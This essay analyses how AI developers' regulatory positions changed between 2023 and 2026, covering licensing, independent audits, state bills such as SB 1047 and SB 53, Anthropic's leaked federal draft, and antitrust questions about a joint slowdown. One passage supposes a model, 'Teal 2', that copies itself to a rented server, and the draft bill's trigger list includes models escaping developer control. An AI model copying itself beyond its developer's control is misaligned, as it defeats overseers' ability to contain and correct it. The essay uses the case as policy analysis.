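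By then, the heads of three leading developers wanted a body that could limit access to dangerous models, though they disagreed about who should run it. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that industry would fund and the government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries. Amodei's proposal is closest to the licences proposed in 2023, although a power to block some models is narrower than a requirement to get permission for each one.

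### Independent audit

Legislators tried several times to require audits before one state succeeded. SB 1047 would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The July 2025 version of SB 53 also included yearly audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The committee set the start for 2030 to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Anthropic's 2023 proposal on red teaming had no such start date. The legislature removed the audits from SB 53 before passing it.

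Illinois kept the audits in its law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports that the law requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) says the law forces companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. An audit of safety practices proves less than that, because a developer could pass by following every step of its written procedure, even if the procedure never included a test for hacking.

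Anthropic has voluntarily accepted closer scrutiny than a yearly audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Amodei compared the arrangement with bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. But Anthropic can send its evaluators away until a law requires them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, who answer to the government.

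### Self-imposed rules

The companies also turned some of these duties into rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Much as in Anthropic's risk threshold, each company named dangerous capabilities to test for and safeguards to add if a model had them. But each judged its own results. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. SB 53 makes large developers follow the framework they publish under the law, so a developer that breaks its framework can now be fined. Developers can revise their frameworks if they publish their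 reasons, and California can then enforce only the revised version.

### What the companies did when the bills arrived

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, the first serious test of the positions companies had taken in 2023. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate the safety of frontier models. Its comment to NTIA had supported developing licensing requirements for future models but had not specified whether Congress or the states should impose them, so opposing a state bill did not contradict it. OpenAI's opposition was harder to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, when he called for a licensing agency and independent audits. In May 2025, Altman reversed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

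Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed as the bill did. In July 2024, it asked the legislature to stop the state from enforcing safety standards before harm occurred, and to focus on punishing companies whose models caused catastrophes. Lawmakers adopted some of its amendments. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. The AI Now Institute called this waffling.

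Amodei later said he had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. If his account is right, Anthropic did more for the bill than its lukewarm letter suggested.

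In 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that if a model above the risk threshold had inadequate safeguards, its developer should halt deployment and notify regulators. Its July 2024 amendments moved away from that position by delaying most enforcement until after a disaster. Anthropic could reply that researchers had not yet established the threshold on which its 2023 procedure depended. That is a fair reason not to enforce a numerical limit, but a weaker one for preventing the state from acting against a company whose safeguards are plainly inadequate.

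The companies' positions were further apart in March 2025, when they answered a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to build up its own ability to test models for national security risks, but did not repeat its request for mandatory outside red teaming.

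When the House voted that spring to block state AI regulation for ten years, Amodei publicly opposed the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the budget bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they followed the EU's code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Accepting the EU's code was reasonable to the extent that it was at least as strict as California's rules, but a federal agreement might have contained almost any terms.

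In 2023 Microsoft asked for more than any of the other companies, including mandatory licences and a new regulator. It has since supported milder measures. It signed the EU's code, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal in 2026, according to Axios. That proposal would begin with voluntary reviews.

OpenAI again supported binding rules in 2026. In its blueprint for a federal framework, it called for third-party audits and mandatory government evaluation before release, but without giving the government power to block models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. Developers had made much the same point about evaluations in 2023. Testers have become much more capable since then, so the objection is now a better reason to phase in the requirements than to abandon them.

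### The bill Anthropic circulated in 2026

Anthropic's June framework was stricter than anything it had supported in 2025. It would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company. Anthropic also proposed ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, such as having an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to developers.

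The framework listed several ways to block dangerous models. An agency might ban further deployments until the developer corrected a violation, or it might have to ask a court for the ban. In urgent cases, a temporary ban could take effect at once and expire unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

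On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous before blocking it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

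Suppose Ostrel's model Teal 2 copies itself to a rented server in six of ten tests, and Ostrel's safeguards are poor. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, Ostrel would halt deployment until someone had determined appropriate safeguards. Under the draft bill, Ostrel could deploy the model unless the Commerce Department convinced a judge that catastrophe was imminent. A model that could copy itself might be very dangerous and still not meet that standard, because nobody would know when or how it would cause harm.

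Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. FRONTIER would set standards for the evaluators, while Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later. Under Anthropic's draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

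Hashim credits the draft with better rules on security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. But its weaker standards for evaluators seem hard to defend, because Anthropic had warned in June about companies looking for lenient evaluators. States would also have lost some of their power to make up for those weaker standards. California could have kept its child-safety laws but not its own rules on disclosure or third-party evaluation of frontier models.

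In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft translated the ideas in the June framework and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

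Mowshowitz objects that a court should review the decision after the government has blocked the model, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. The temporary ban in Anthropic's own framework would largely meet this objection. A mistaken block would cost Ostrel a few weeks of sales, but the harm from a mistaken release might be impossible to remedy. The ban would need a short time limit because the government could misuse the power, and its improvised interventions that summer gave Anthropic some reason to worry about that.

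### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of the leaked draft accused Anthropic of supporting strong rules in principle and weak ones in practice. According to 华尔街见闻, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at talking about safety legislation but that "Anthropic must now be judged by its actions". Others complained instead that a private company was designing strict laws to hold back open-source competitors. The first criticism could be made at least as strongly of OpenAI, given the change between Altman's 2023 testimony and his 2025 warning.

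The companies may have objected to bad drafting rather than to the duties themselves. The best test is whether a company comes to support a bill once lawmakers fix the faults it named. Anthropic did so, hesitantly, with SB 1047, but OpenAI and Google still opposed the bill after its August amendments. Bad drafting is a less useful explanation for the leaked draft, because Anthropic wrote it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its assigned task. This may explain why the draft was incomplete, but not why the clauses it did contain were weaker than the framework.

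Another reply is that state rules conflict. Different definitions and deadlines do raise costs, and these burden a start-up more than Google. But state rules on frontier safety have conflicted only modestly. New York largely copied California, and a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines. Wanting a single national rule is also different from wanting no binding rule. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in return for a voluntary federal scheme, which would have removed duties as well as conflicts. Its 2026 blueprint fits the argument about conflicting rules much better.

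Congress has treated federal duties and limits on state regulation as a bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Cimino noted that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit state regulation. Supporting some federal override may therefore be necessary to get a federal duty, and the bargain is worthwhile if that duty is worth more than the state laws it replaces.

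In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for good detailed rules, so Anthropic supported transparency first. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities then convinced him that it was time for mandatory testing and a power to block models.

This is a good explanation of why Anthropic asked for more in 2026 than in 2025, but it explains the earlier change less well. In June 2023 Anthropic asked for mandatory outside red teaming and registration of training runs. Its requests then became more modest by 2025, even though the evidence of danger had grown. Amodei doesn't mention those earlier requests, but he does give another reason for asking for less, which is that transparency and similar measures "felt like all that was possible". That is plausible, given the veto of SB 1047 and the revocation of Biden's order, but it means that Anthropic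 adjusted its requests to politics as well as to evidence.

Anthropic's actions on state law also count in its favour. After SB 53 passed, it promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key role in passing the Illinois law, 华尔街见闻 reports. On this record, Anthropic seems to have supported binding rules more consistently than OpenAI or Google, but to have been too willing to weaken them in the two bills it helped to draft.

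### The antitrust request, three years later

In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to explain how competitors could coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. By September 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, was proposing much more ambitious coordination, in which AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.

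Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, 12 September. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that the companies had agreed to make AI progress slower than it would be under competition, and so reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several labs about the pressure not to slow down alone.

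The plaintiffs' case depends on showing that the companies agreed to slow down together. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An essay and some approving replies are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since nobody had set a limit on training, a starting date or a way to check compliance. The case would be much stronger if the companies later adopted such terms.

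A joint pause in AI development could violate antitrust law even if the companies' aim was safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this was no defence, because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public. *Lawfare*, a legal publication, has called for legal protection for cooperation on safety, and one of its articles describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem (Lawfare).

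Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver. Huamani reports that Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Neither the guidance Anthropic requested in 2023 nor a simple promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would have prevented a private lawsuit. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, as long as they stay within the agreement's terms.

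Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Even if the companies are sincere, a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead, and they would have no obligation to consider what customers or smaller rivals wanted.

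In November, Amodei's principles for legislation included speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress set the limit, elected officials would decide the pace, which would answer much of Karpf's objection. It would also remove most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.
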